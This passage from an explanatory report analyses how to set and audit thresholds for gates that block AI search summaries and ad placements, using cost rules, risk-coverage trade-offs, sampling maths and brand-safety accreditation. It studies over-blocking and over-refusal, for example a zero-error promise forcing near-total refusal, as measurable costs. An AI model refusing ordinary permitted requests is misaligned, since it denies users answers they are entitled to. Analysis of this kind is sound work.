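Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose a classifier was calibrated on a test set in which half the requests were unfit, and it gives a request a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1 that it is unfit. Where only 1% of requests are unfit, the odds before seeing the request are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, which is about an 8% chance. Elkan derives the general correction, which assumes that only the mix of fit and unfit requests has changed, but in breaking news the requests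 themselves change as well.

But the scores don't have to be accurate everywhere. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, if the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. A team that can check only a few hundred scores should concentrate on those near the threshold.

### Chow's rule and selective classification

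This way of setting a threshold is much older than AI summaries. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow's classic paper on pattern recognition, gives the best rule for a system that may decline to classify an input. If a mistake carries a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of c, the system should find the most likely label and reject the input when the chance that this label is wrong exceeds c. With c = 0.1, a mail-sorting machine would pass an envelope to a clerk when it had more than a 10% chance of misreading the address.

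The gate's rule is Chow's rule with outcomes measured from a different baseline. Compared with showing a good summary, blocking loses b and showing a bad summary loses b + m. Dividing both losses by b + m, so that the larger equals 1, gives c = b ÷ (b + m).

Later researchers call this kind of problem selective classification. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe such a system as a classifier plus a function that decides whether to use its output. They judge it by two quantities:

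- Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers.
- Risk is the error rate among the answered cases.

In the worked example, the system without a gate has 100% coverage and a risk of 1%. The gate reduces coverage to 94.2% and risk to 0.11%. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. Changing the threshold moves the system along its curve, while a better classifier can give lower risk at the same coverage.

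As the permitted error rate approaches zero, the share of cases a classifier must reject can rise very steeply. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that for linear classifiers, a simple and common type, guaranteeing no mistakes sometimes requires rejecting every case. A promise that an AI feature will never give a dangerous answer could likewise require it to refuse nearly every request.

A company that doesn't want to state its costs can set a different goal, such as the highest coverage with an error rate of at most 2%, or the lowest error rate with coverage of at least 95%. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that both goals lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, with a single threshold on the expected error. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a method meant to find such a rule from a sample of labeled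 cases, so that the error rate stays below the target with a chosen level of confidence.

Franc and colleagues' rule may require a random choice for cases that fall right on the threshold in order to meet a target exactly. This is awkward for search, because if thousands of people type the same query and it falls on the threshold, some would get a summary and others wouldn't.

### A second, slower check

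The gate in the example wrongly blocks 49,500 requests. A slower, more accurate check could review every request the gate blocks. Suppose this check releases 80% of the wrongly blocked requests but also 5% of the correctly blocked ones. Then 18,450 requests stay blocked, of which 46.3% are correct blocks, and misses rise from 1,000 to 1,450.

| Design | Wrong blocks | Misses | Coverage | Risk | Cheapest design if a miss costs |
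|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | 10,000 | 100% | 1.00% | Less than 1.2 wrong blocks |
| Gate with second check | 9,900 | 1,450 | 98.2% | 0.15% | 1.2 to 88 wrong blocks |
| Gate alone | 49,500 | 1,000 | 94.2% | 0.11% | 88 to 940 wrong blocks |
| Feature off for everyone | 990,000 | 0 | 0% | – | More than 940 wrong blocks |

The figure of 88 comes from dividing the 39,600 wrong blocks that the second check removes by the 450 misses it adds.

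These ranges leave out the cost of running the check. If a miss does as much harm as 20 wrong blocks, the second check prevents the equivalent of 30,600 wrong blocks (39,600 − 20 × 450). It runs 58,500 times, so it is worth using if the cost of each run is smaller than the harm of about half a wrong block. The delay affects only the 5.85% of requests that the gate flagged, and those users could see the ordinary results while they wait.

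Two-stage checks are common in other fields, but they can save little computation when the first stage raises many false alarms. *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) tested a lightweight screen on 249 images of fabric, 20 of which showed defects. The screen caught all 20 but also flagged 113 of the 229 good images, so 85% of the images it sent to the slower model were false alarms. The design saved only 5.1% of computation, compared with a projected 44.6% if the screen had wrongly flagged about 1% of good images. The worked example has nearly the same share of false alarms among flagged cases, but its screen flags far fewer cases overall.

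A poor first stage can also lose cases permanently. *WebOverlay* (2026) tested a fast screen before a slower model that finds overlays, the elements that cover part of a web page. To keep every real overlay, the screen had to forward 98.9% of the 2,364 pages. Halving the slower model's workload lost about a third of the real overlays. The second check in the worked example likewise can't catch the 1,000 unfit requests that the gate let through, because it never receives them.

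Testing the two stages separately can give a misleading estimate of how well they work together. *Cascade Detector Analysis and Application to Biomedical Microscopy* (2025) multiplies the stages' false positive rates, and likewise their catch rates, on the assumption that the stages make mistakes independently. But two classifiers trained on similar data will probably get the same requests wrong. A check that clears 80% of ordinary harmless requests might clear only 40% of the harmless requests that the gate had wrongly flagged. In the example, 38,250 requests would then stay blocked, only 22.4% of them correctly. A team should therefore test the second check on requests that the gate has flagged.

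### Thresholds by topic

A wrong answer about a medicine dose can do more damage than one about a film's release date, so a single threshold for every request will be too strict for some subjects and too lenient for others. Elkan's banking example shows how much the threshold can vary. The bank loses the full amount of a fraudulent payment it approves and earns 2% on a legitimate one. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, while refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because the customer is annoyed. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%.

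The harm from a wrong block can vary too. The threshold for blocking should be higher for a voice assistant that has no good fallback than for a search page with plenty of reliable links.

Separate thresholds can also compensate for imperfect scores. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a threshold for each class. For example, if a classifier consistently overstates the risk of questions about breast cancer, a higher threshold for that subject would offset some of the error.

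Sharma and colleagues varied the thresholds in their multi-stage system, described earlier, by subject and by the user's trust level. They report that, compared with a single fixed threshold of 0.6, wrong blocks fell from 25% to 3% in creative writing and from 15% to 2% in medicine. Recall across the test also rose from 80% to 98%.

These results deserve caution because the sample is small, with false positives falling from 15 to 3. The medical result is also hard to explain. The system blocks requests whose safety score is below the threshold, so raising the medical threshold to 0.95 should cause more wrong blocks, not fewer, if the scores stay the same. Allowances for trusted users might explain the drop, but the topic thresholds can't.

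The same system's strict mode had a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%. If half of the test prompts were unsafe, a gate that blocked every prompt would get the same result.

Some subjects may be so dangerous that no realistic threshold would work. If a miss is a million times as bad as a wrong block, the gate should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being unfit, and no classifier can estimate such small probabilities reliably. Anthropic's decision to launch a model with nearly all biology questions blocked makes more sense given this limit, though blocking a harmless question, such as one about giraffes, still counts as a wrong block.

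### Caps on blocking

A company can also cap wrong blocks directly, for example at 1% of fit requests. The gate in the worked example exceeds this limit because it wrongly blocks 5%. With the second check, it wrongly blocks 9,900 of 990,000 fit requests, which is exactly 1% and just meets the limit.

A cap on all blocks is easier to enforce than a cap on wrong blocks, because the company can count blocks without judging which were wrong. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method that minimizes the cost of errors while keeping the overall rejection rate below a set level. But such a cap can fail when the gate matters most. If the cap is 2% of requests and a crisis raises the unfit share to 3%, even a perfect classifier has to let through 10,000 unfit requests per million. A cap on wrong blocks avoids this problem, but someone has to review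 a sample of blocked requests to enforce it.

Errors can also stay under an overall cap while being concentrated in one subject or group. The 49,500 wrong blocks in the example could include 40% of 100,000 fit health requests and only about 1% of other fit requests. Classifiers often flag harmless statements about some minorities, so a company should set separate caps for subjects and for groups of people, as well as an overall cap.

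### Milder responses

Instead of switching the feature off for a doubtful request, a search engine could show selected sources without a summary, add a warning, or give a shorter answer with only the facts the sources agree on. For the liver-test searches, a short answer could have said that normal ranges vary with age and sex and that people should use the range on their own lab report.

The cost rule extends to these options, because the gate can choose whichever response has the lowest expected cost. Suppose a wrong block costs 1 and a miss costs 20. A shorter answer costs 0.2 when the request is fit, because the user loses some useful detail, and 8 when it is unfit, because it prevents 60% of the harm. The best choices are then:

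- a full answer if the chance that the request is unfit is below 1.6%;
- a shorter answer if it is between 1.6% and 9.1%;
- a block if it is above 9.1%.

A gate that could only give a full answer or block would have blocked everything above 4.8%. The shorter answer replaces some of those blocks, as well as some full answers that the two-option gate would have let through.

A milder response is useful only if it prevents a fair amount of harm. If the shorter answer prevented only 10% of the harm, its loss on unfit requests would be 18, and either a full answer or a block would be better at every level of risk. Companies should test whether people act on a warning before using one instead of a block. Apple's warning that AI summaries may change the meaning of a headline may be accurate, but that doesn't show that it prevents mistakes.

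Milder responses work better when the output is likely to be wrong than when the subject is unsuitable for the feature. A warning about accuracy doesn't help someone who sees the details of a relative's suicide in a news summary. A list of sources would at least keep those details out of the summary.

### A gate or an instruction?

A company could skip the separate gate and tell the model when to abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the required confidence in the instructions of accuracy tests. For example, a model might be told to answer only if it is more than 90% sure, because a mistake loses 9 points and a correct answer gains one. A gate with m = 9b follows the same rule.

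Several experiments suggest that models don't follow such instructions well. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a right answer, none for abstaining, and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models hardly abstained more as the penalty rose, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test on which they were often wrong.

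The researchers then applied the threshold to each model's stated confidence instead of letting the model decide whether to answer. On the hard test, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models. GPT-5 nano rose from −0.688 to −0.004. But every score was still below zero, the score a model would get by never answering. The rule also had to rely on badly calibrated confidence. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence, for example, averaged 89%.

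Other work is more mixed. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) also found leading models "penalty-blind" when instructions stated a penalty, but training with penalties produced models suited to different levels of risk. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 27B did respond to a stated threshold, though it gave its own confidence only about two thirds of the weight it should have. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) aims to train a single model to follow any stated target, which would make an external threshold unnecessary. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, however, models trained for one fixed penalty did better than a model trained to adapt to different penalties.

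Terven and colleagues compared the approaches directly. Besides the calibrated filter, they trained a separate "selector" on 8,000 of the model's answers to predict which were right. The averages for the trivia questions were:

| Method | Questions answered | Wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the instructions | 79.4% | 42.9% |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% |

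The selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer mistakes, so it was better however heavily mistakes were weighed against unanswered questions. It did less well on NQ-Open, a different set of questions, where it answered 9.5% and 43.0% of those answers were marked wrong. The required confidence levels of 65% and 85% should have kept errors well below that. The automatic marking rejected some correct answers, but the results still didn't show that the selector was better than never answering. A gate calibrated on one kind of question may therefore need recalibrating for another.

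Gates and instructions can also fail on different questions. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested both on 50 items with three older OpenAI models. The gate blocked an answer if the average of three measures was too low: how consistent the answer was when the model repeated the task, how little it changed when the question was reworded, and how much it overlapped with the supplied text. With GPT-4o, the instruction caused one wrong abstention on 10 answerable items and the gate caused none. But the gate let through 7 of 10 answers based on conflicting sources, because the model consistently answered from one source. Letting either method block an answer stopped all 10 of these answers but kept the instruction's wrong abstention. With only 10 items of each type, these results are very rough.

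The drawback of a separate check was much clearer in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026). They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on science questions with images, after altering about half the questions to make them unanswerable.

| Method | Correct abstentions on unanswerable questions | Correct answers on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 1.2% | 60.7% |
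| Strong instruction to abstain | 41.7% | 59.7% |
| Ordinary instructions and a separate verifier | 82.9% | 38.2% |

The strong instruction was worth using, since it stopped many bad answers and almost no good ones. Whether to go further and use the verifier depends on how common unanswerable questions are and how harmful a miss is compared with a lost answer. If only 1% of questions were unanswerable, as in the worked example, the verifier would prevent 4,120 more misses per million questions than the strong instruction, but lose about 213,000 correct answers. A miss would have to be about 52 times as harmful as a lost answer to justify using the verifier. This slightly overstates the case against the verifier, which also stopped some wrong answers to answerable questions.

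These experiments tested whether models abstain when they are likely to be wrong, not when a subject is unsuitable, and most of the models are at least a year old. Newer ones may follow instructions to abstain more reliably. A separate gate still has a practical advantage because its owner can change the threshold when the consequences of mistakes change, and measure the effect, without retraining the model.

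### Can anyone put numbers on these costs?

The main objection to the cost rule is that nobody knows m or b. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls it impractical to match penalties to real harms, because the harms depend on the problem, the application and the users. Franc and colleagues note that the costs of a rejection and a mistake may be in different units. It is hard to say how many lost summaries are as bad as one patient skipping a follow-up appointment.

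Using a prediction to make a decision requires a threshold, and every threshold implies how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Vickers and colleagues explain that a doctor who orders a biopsy when the risk of serious cancer exceeds 10% is treating a missed cancer as 9 times worse than a needless biopsy. A company that sets its gate at 5% has likewise decided that one miss is as bad as 19 wrong blocks, even if nobody has said so. If the company states this ratio, other people can challenge it.

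People can also choose the same design without agreeing on exactly how much worse a miss is than a wrong block. Vickers and colleagues recommend comparing the options over the whole range of reasonable preferences. In the worked example, the gate with a second check does the least total harm whenever a miss is between 1.2 and 88 times as bad as a wrong block. Two people who put the ratio at 5 and 50 can therefore choose the same design, although they would still disagree about its exact threshold.

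This reply is much weaker when the two kinds of error harm different people. A needless biopsy and a missed cancer would both harm the same patient, who can weigh one against the other. In advertising, the brand bears the cost of most misses and the publisher bears the cost of most wrong blocks. Suppose a bad placement costs the brand 100, while a wrong block costs the brand 1 and the publisher 10. The brand should block pages with more than a 1% chance of being unfit if it counts only its own losses, but the threshold rises to about 10% if it also counts the publisher's.

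For an AI feature, the same mistake of counting only the company's losses can make the gate too lenient. Suppose a wrong medical summary does 2 units of harm to the company through bad publicity and 18 to the user, while blocking a correct one does 1 unit of harm to the company and almost none to the user. The threshold for blocking is then a 33% chance of error if only the company's losses count, but about 5% if the user's count too.

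The formula can't determine whose losses should count. Adding up losses can also leave a small group with most of the wrong blocks if everyone else gains enough, which is a good reason to combine the formula with separate caps. When the same person bears both kinds of loss, as with a summary that affects only its reader, the company could let that person choose the threshold.

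## How can a gate be audited?

Setting a threshold requires an estimate of both kinds of error. But once a gate blocks a summary, nobody sees what the user would have got, so nobody can check directly whether the answer would have been good. Similarly, banks never learn whether the people they refused a loan would have repaid it.

When a gate blocks a query, reviewers have no answer to check. This matters most when the gate blocks likely errors, since reviewers can often judge an unfit subject from the query alone. It can also make the gate stricter over time. If engineers retrain it on complaints about answers that people saw, the new training data will include bad answers the gate let through but no queries it wrongly blocked.

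### Recovering the missing answers

The company that runs the gate can also generate the blocked answers in the background and save them for reviewers, while users still get the fallback. It should do this at the time of the request, because the news and the available sources may soon change. Reviewers should get these answers unlabeled and mixed with ones that users saw, because a reviewer who knows that the gate blocked an answer may look harder for faults in it.

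An unseen answer can't show whether people would have found it helpful or acted on its mistakes. Some saved requests will be very private, such as those about illness or suicide, so the company should remove identifying details and delete the records quickly. For a few subjects, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, even an unseen answer is a hazard, so reviewers should judge only the request.

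Another method is to let a small random share of blocked requests through and observe what users do next. This gives better evidence, but some people will get bad answers. The gate in the previous section's example blocks 58,500 of 1,000,000 requests: 50,000 with fairly low scores, of which 3% are unfit, and 8,500 with high scores, of which 88% are unfit. Releasing 1% of the low-scoring group would produce 500 answers, about 15 of them to unfit requests, while releasing 1% of the high-scoring group would produce 85 answers, about 75 of them to unfit requests. Random release therefore makes sense only for low-scoring requests on subjects where a bad answer does little damage, such as film release dates.

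The gate should also record the reason for every block, the classifier's score, the threshold, the gate's version and every rule that the request triggered. Suppose a keyword rule is recorded as the reason for 10,000 blocks, but a classifier would also have stopped 8,000 of those requests. Deleting the keyword rule would let through only 2,000 of them.

### Counting errors from a sample

Over-blocking is cheap to measure once reviewers can see the blocked requests and answers. In the example, 9,000 of the 58,500 blocks are correct, or 15.4%. If reviewers grade 500 blocks chosen at random, they should find about 77 correct ones. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

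1.96 × √(0.154 × 0.846 ÷ 500) = 0.032,

or about 3 percentage points. The company would learn that it had wrongly blocked roughly 47,600 to 51,400 requests. Equally precise estimates for each of 20 subjects would take about 10,000 reviews.

Misses are much harder to count because they make up only 1,000 of the 941,500 requests that the gate let through, or about 0.1%. A random sample of 3,000 of those requests would contain only about three misses. If reviewers found exactly three, the true total could be anywhere from about 190 to 2,750, and the gate's recall could be anywhere from 77% to 98%.

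Finding no misses would also prove little. By a common rule of thumb, the upper limit on the miss rate would then be 3 divided by the sample size, which is 0.1% here, or about 940 misses. To estimate the total number of misses to within 10%, reviewers would have to find nearly 400 of them, which means grading about 360,000 requests.

Reviewers' mistakes add to the problem. If they wrongly mark 1% of good answers as unfit, a sample of 3,000 will produce about 30 false misses and three real ones. A second reviewer should therefore check every suspected miss.

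Targeted sampling solves only part of the problem. Suppose 20,000 of the requests that got through scored just below the threshold, and they include 600 of the 1,000 misses. Reviewers who grade 1,000 of these should find about 30 misses, enough to estimate the total in this group as 600, give or take 210. If they spend their other 2,000 reviews on the remaining 921,500 requests, they will probably find one miss or none. Even if they find none, those requests could still contain as many as about 1,400 misses.

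The same 3,000 reviews therefore turn up about ten times as many misses, which is very useful for improving the gate. But they hardly narrow the estimate of total misses, because the classifier's most confident mistakes are still scattered among hundreds of thousands of good requests. Integral Ad Science rated the page with a racial slur in its title "very low" risk in every visible category, so that page would be in this large group, far from the threshold.

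The company can also plant test requests that experts have already judged unfit. If the gate blocks 180 out of 200, its recall on requests like these is about 90%, give or take 4 points. This test takes little effort, but it covers only the dangers the experts thought of.

### What outsiders can test

Outsiders can't draw a random sample of a search engine's traffic, so their results depend on where they get their test queries. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* took its questions from ORCAS, a public collection of 10.4 million Bing searches. The collection leaves out rare, offensive and pornographic searches, so it is a poor source of queries that a gate ought to block. Trending searches, which Xu and colleagues used, underrepresent some subjects that people search for every day. Baby care and pregnancy, for example, make up only 0.05% of the trends in one large archive.

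**Reading ratings in page code** shows how a brand-safety tool rated an article but not whether advertisers acted on the rating. Only some publishers load ratings in the browser, so Smith and colleagues had to assume that a publisher's decision to load them was unrelated to the ratings themselves. They plan to test this assumption. The method can still reveal useful patterns. In their sample, Integral Ad Science flagged every Daily Mail article and none from Investors.com, so a publisher could ask whether the tool had rated the articles or just the sites.

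**Looking for hidden answers** can recover some of the missing evidence, as it did for 157 of the baby-care and pregnancy questions. It can't help when a gate acts before the model writes an answer. It also depends on Google including hidden answers in its pages, which Google could stop doing at any time. A year later, Xu and colleagues found only seven pages with a hidden notice that no Overview was available, but they were collecting visible Overviews, so hidden drafts may still exist.

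An outsider can also ask a similar product without the gate the blocked question. Journalists did this when they asked the Gemini app who won the 2020 election, and it answered correctly. This shows that the company's technology can answer the question, but the blocked feature might have answered differently.

Rewording a query or changing one name in it can expose a rule about particular words or people. Google explained the missing Overview on Donald Trump and dementia by saying that its systems were "not always 100 percent consistent", according to MobileSyrup. Auditors can test this explanation by trying many pairs of names. When Xu and colleagues repeated a search on a later day, the outcome changed about 4% of the time. At that rate, someone who compared 100 pairs of politicians would find about four mismatches by chance, and could publicize the most striking one. The rate may be higher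 for queries close to the threshold.

Mismatches in a consistent direction are much stronger evidence. If 10 pairs of Republicans and Democrats produced mismatches, and the missing Overview was for the same party every time, the probability of that by chance would be 1 in 512. Auditors should save their results before publishing, because the company may change the gate once people start talking about it.

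**Changing location** can show that a block applies in one country but not another, as it did for AI Mode and the 2020 election. It doesn't show the reason, which could be a local law, a political judgment or a feature that Google has updated in only some countries. Xu and colleagues searched only from Northern Virginia, so they limit their conclusions to the US.

A service may also respond differently to an automated test than to an ordinary user. Xu and colleagues disguised their software as a normal browser and had it type each query one character at a time, with random pauses. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by typing 1,000 queries by hand, but few teams could do that every week.

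**Comparing several classifiers** on the same items gives a minimum error rate without human judgments. If two tools answering the same yes-or-no question disagree on 20% of pages, their error rates must add up to at least 20%, so at least one tool is wrong on 10% or more. Agreement does not show that the error rates are low, because both tools can make the same mistake.

None of these methods is good at finding misses in advertising, where an outsider has to look for ads on pages that are clearly unsuitable. Adalytics asked marketers from several large brands whether they considered its examples unsafe, which is better than relying on its own opinion. But a verification company's code in an ad doesn't prove that the advertiser had bought blocking, since the code may only check for fraud or visibility.

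Advertisers could do this audit better themselves if they knew where their ads had run. One marketer at a Fortune 500 company told Adalytics that none of the platforms the company used provided reports by page address by default. With those reports, the company could draw a random sample of its own placements and estimate how many were unsafe.

### What accreditation checks

The advertising industry also has formal audits. Before the Media Rating Council (MRC), an American industry body, accredits a company that measures audiences or ads, an independent firm audits the company. The MRC's accreditation of YouTube, quoted by Social Media Today, means that the service complies with the MRC's standards and with "the procedures described in Google's answers to the MRC questionnaire". Part of the audit therefore tests whether Google follows the procedures it described.

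Some of the standards cover how companies build their classifiers. According to PPC Land's *MRC restricts property level ad verification from brand safety claims*, developers must evaluate a model on data they didn't train it on. Human reviewers need training, supervision and regular assessments, and companies need a policy on how old their data may be. These requirements are sensible, but an outsider would find it very hard to check whether a company meets them.

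Smith and colleagues point out that the MRC's guidelines contain no specific definitions or examples of safe and unsafe content. Two companies could therefore both follow approved procedures and still rate the same article differently.

Accreditation can also cover much less than its name suggests. IAB's *Guidelines for the Conduct of Ad Verification* (2012) set the rules for "property-level" checks, which classify a site or page from its text and keywords. They don't require a company to examine images, video or audio. In 2018, the MRC added a stricter "content-level" standard that requires this, but few companies volunteered for it. Many went on selling property-level checks as brand safety. In 2024, for example, DoubleVerify's website described its accreditation as covering "property-level brand safety and suitability", according to Adalytics.

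The MRC has now restricted this wording. Ivie, Torrieri and colleagues (2025), in *Policy for Property-Level Ad Verification Representations*, gave companies six months, until April 2026, to stop calling text-only checks "brand safety" or lose their accreditation. They may still use the word "suitability". They must also disclose:

- that their checks exclude images, video and audio;
- when an unrated page takes the rating of its whole site;
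- how often they revisit pages and how long they keep an old rating;
- the errors in their classifications, including those that come from sampling;
- any use of app-store descriptions or reviews to rate an app.

The disclosure about whole-site ratings could be especially useful to publishers, because a newspaper can't correct an article's rating by changing the article if the tool never read the article.

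Even the MRC's own listings have been unclear. In *Responses to inquiries with the Media Rating Council on TrueView skippable in-stream ads* (Pinelli), an MRC executive acknowledges that the MRC listed Google's accreditation for YouTube brand safety without saying that the accreditation excluded ads on other sites in Google's video network.

Audits are also voluntary, so advertisers can't learn much from them about the companies that avoid them. The Media Rating Council's *MRC Accreditation Updates* (2025) records that Meta won accreditation in June 2025 for its brand-safety controls on the Facebook and Instagram feeds, including a published error rate. Meta withdrew from the audits less than four months later and lost its accreditation, according to Daily Research News Online's *Meta Opts Out of MRC Brand Safety Audit* (2025), which adds that Snap and the advertising company GumGum had recently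 withdrawn too. Other companies are still joining, including Zefr, which rates videos for advertisers and says it is the first independent company to win content-level accreditation for its ratings of YouTube.

### What "99% safe" means

Google says that the YouTube ads covered by its accreditation are 99% brand safe. The figure comes from an error rate:

ads shown on unsafe content ÷ all ads shown

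To measure misses, Google's reviewers grade 1,000 randomly chosen ad impressions a day, five days a week, and Google averages the results over 60 days, or 60,000 impressions. If the owner of the example gate graded 60,000 of the requests the gate let through, the owner would find about 64 misses and could estimate the total number of misses to within about 25%.

Google says only that the error rate is under 1%, with a margin of error between 5% and 10% of the measured value. For a simple random sample of 60,000, the margin would be 8% at an error rate of 1% and 10% at a rate of about 0.64%. If Google calculates its margin in the usual way, the true rate is probably between about 0.64% and 1%. A 5% margin would require an error rate of about 2.5%, which is inconsistent with a rate below 1%.

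The larger problem is what a figure like this leaves out. In the example, only 1% of requests are unfit, so the company could switch the gate off and still say that 99% of its answers went to fit requests. With the gate on, it could choose from several accurate claims:

| Claim | Calculation |
|---|---|
| 99.9% of the requests it let through were fit | 940,500 ÷ 941,500 |
| 95% of its decisions were right | 949,500 ÷ 1,000,000 |
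| It caught 90% of unfit requests | 9,000 ÷ 10,000 |
| 15% of its blocks were right | 9,000 ÷ 58,500 |

Like the 99.9%, YouTube's figure doesn't show how much unsafe content the classifiers caught or how many safe videos they wrongly barred from carrying ads. If Google barred half of all safe videos at random, its error rate would rise, but only because fewer safe ads would remain in the denominator. If it instead barred the half of all videos with the highest risk scores, the error rate would probably fall, even though many more creators would lose money.

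The accreditation that Google describes also excludes live streams, YouTube on connected TVs and videos embedded in other sites. It excluded Shorts, YouTube's short videos, but they later received their own accreditation, according to PPC Land's *YouTube Shorts gets its first MRC brand safety accreditation*. Google also can't grade videos that have been deleted or made private. It considers the effect insignificant, but if people delete offensive videos more often than other videos, the measured error rate will be too low.

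"Unsafe" here means below GARM's floor. That definition is public, but GARM has closed and can no longer revise it. If an ad runs beside a lawful video that the advertiser wanted to avoid, the placement doesn't count as an error.

### Appeals

People can contest a decision only if they know about it. YouTube shows creators in its partner program whether each of their videos may carry ads. A news publisher that loads brand-safety ratings can see from them how a tool rated an article, but not why, or which advertisers stayed away because of the rating.

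Smith and colleagues want publishers to have a way to appeal and companies to give a reason for every rating. They argue that because advertisers and publishers ultimately pay for the tools, together they could force the companies to accept this. Publishers may have less power than Smith and colleagues suggest, because advertisers choose the tools and lose little when the tools wrongly block content.

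The speed of an appeal matters as much as the right to make one. If a story earns most of its money on its first day, reversing a wrong flag three days later will help only if the company also fixes what caused it. A publisher whose court reports keep getting flagged for violence would gain more from a fix to the classifier than from winning appeals story by story.

Appeals are also a poor way to measure error rates. If a company upholds 120 of 200 appeals, 60% of the appealed decisions were wrong, but publishers presumably appealed the ones that looked worst. Small publishers may not have the staff to appeal, and nobody appeals a decision that let their page carry ads. For AI features, it would help to show a short notice with the reason for the block and a link for reporting a mistake, though for sensitive searches the notice might upset people.

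### Does any law require an audit?

No major law in the EU or the US clearly requires a search company to count the AI answers it withholds. The EU's Digital Services Act probably comes closest. Every year, very large search engines, including Google's, must assess the risks of their systems and pay for an independent audit. The risks include effects on elections, public health and people's freedom to receive information, so an auditor could reasonably examine a gate that blocked answers about a European election. But the Act doesn't specifically require Google to report blocked answers or to estimate how many were blocked by mistake.

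The Act requires companies to publish error indicators for automated content moderation, but it defines moderation as action against material that a service's users provide. Google writes its Overviews itself, so a decision not to show one probably falls outside that definition.

The same distinction affects appeals in advertising. If YouTube stops a creator in the EU from earning ad money for breaking its rules, the Act generally entitles the creator to an explanation, a complaint process and access to an outside dispute body. The Act gives a newspaper no similar rights when an advertiser's software blocks bids on one of its articles.

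Researchers may be able to learn more than auditors. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from the largest platforms and search engines under the Act. A team could ask Google for a sample of blocked health queries, but it would have to show that the data would help it study a serious risk in the EU. Google could also object, for example on security or trade secret grounds.

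Other recent rules are less relevant to auditing a gate. The EU's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content, but when a gate blocks an answer, there is no content to label. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. That could apply to a gate that blocks questions about biological weapons, but not to one that blocks summaries of liver tests.

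Xu and colleagues note that the European Commission and Britain's competition authority have both targeted Overviews, and that US courts have acknowledged harm to publishers. Publishers are complaining about the traffic they lose when Overviews appear, so these cases give Google little reason to count the Overviews it wrongly withholds.

### Figures an operator could publish

Xu and colleagues ask Google for clearer rules on when Overviews appear, performance targets for each subject and tools that let independent researchers collect data. Publishing every rule would help people get around the gate, but totals by subject would give away much less. An operator could publish these figures every three months:

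- the number of requests and the share blocked, by subject, country and reason;
- the share of a random sample of blocks that were wrong, with the sample size and margin of error;
- the estimated number of misses, with its upper limit and an explanation of how reviewers chose the sample;
- the share of all fit requests that the gate blocked, including separate figures for requests that mention particular groups of people;
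- the number of appeals, the share upheld and the typical time to a correction;
- the start date of every temporary block, and the date when someone will review it.
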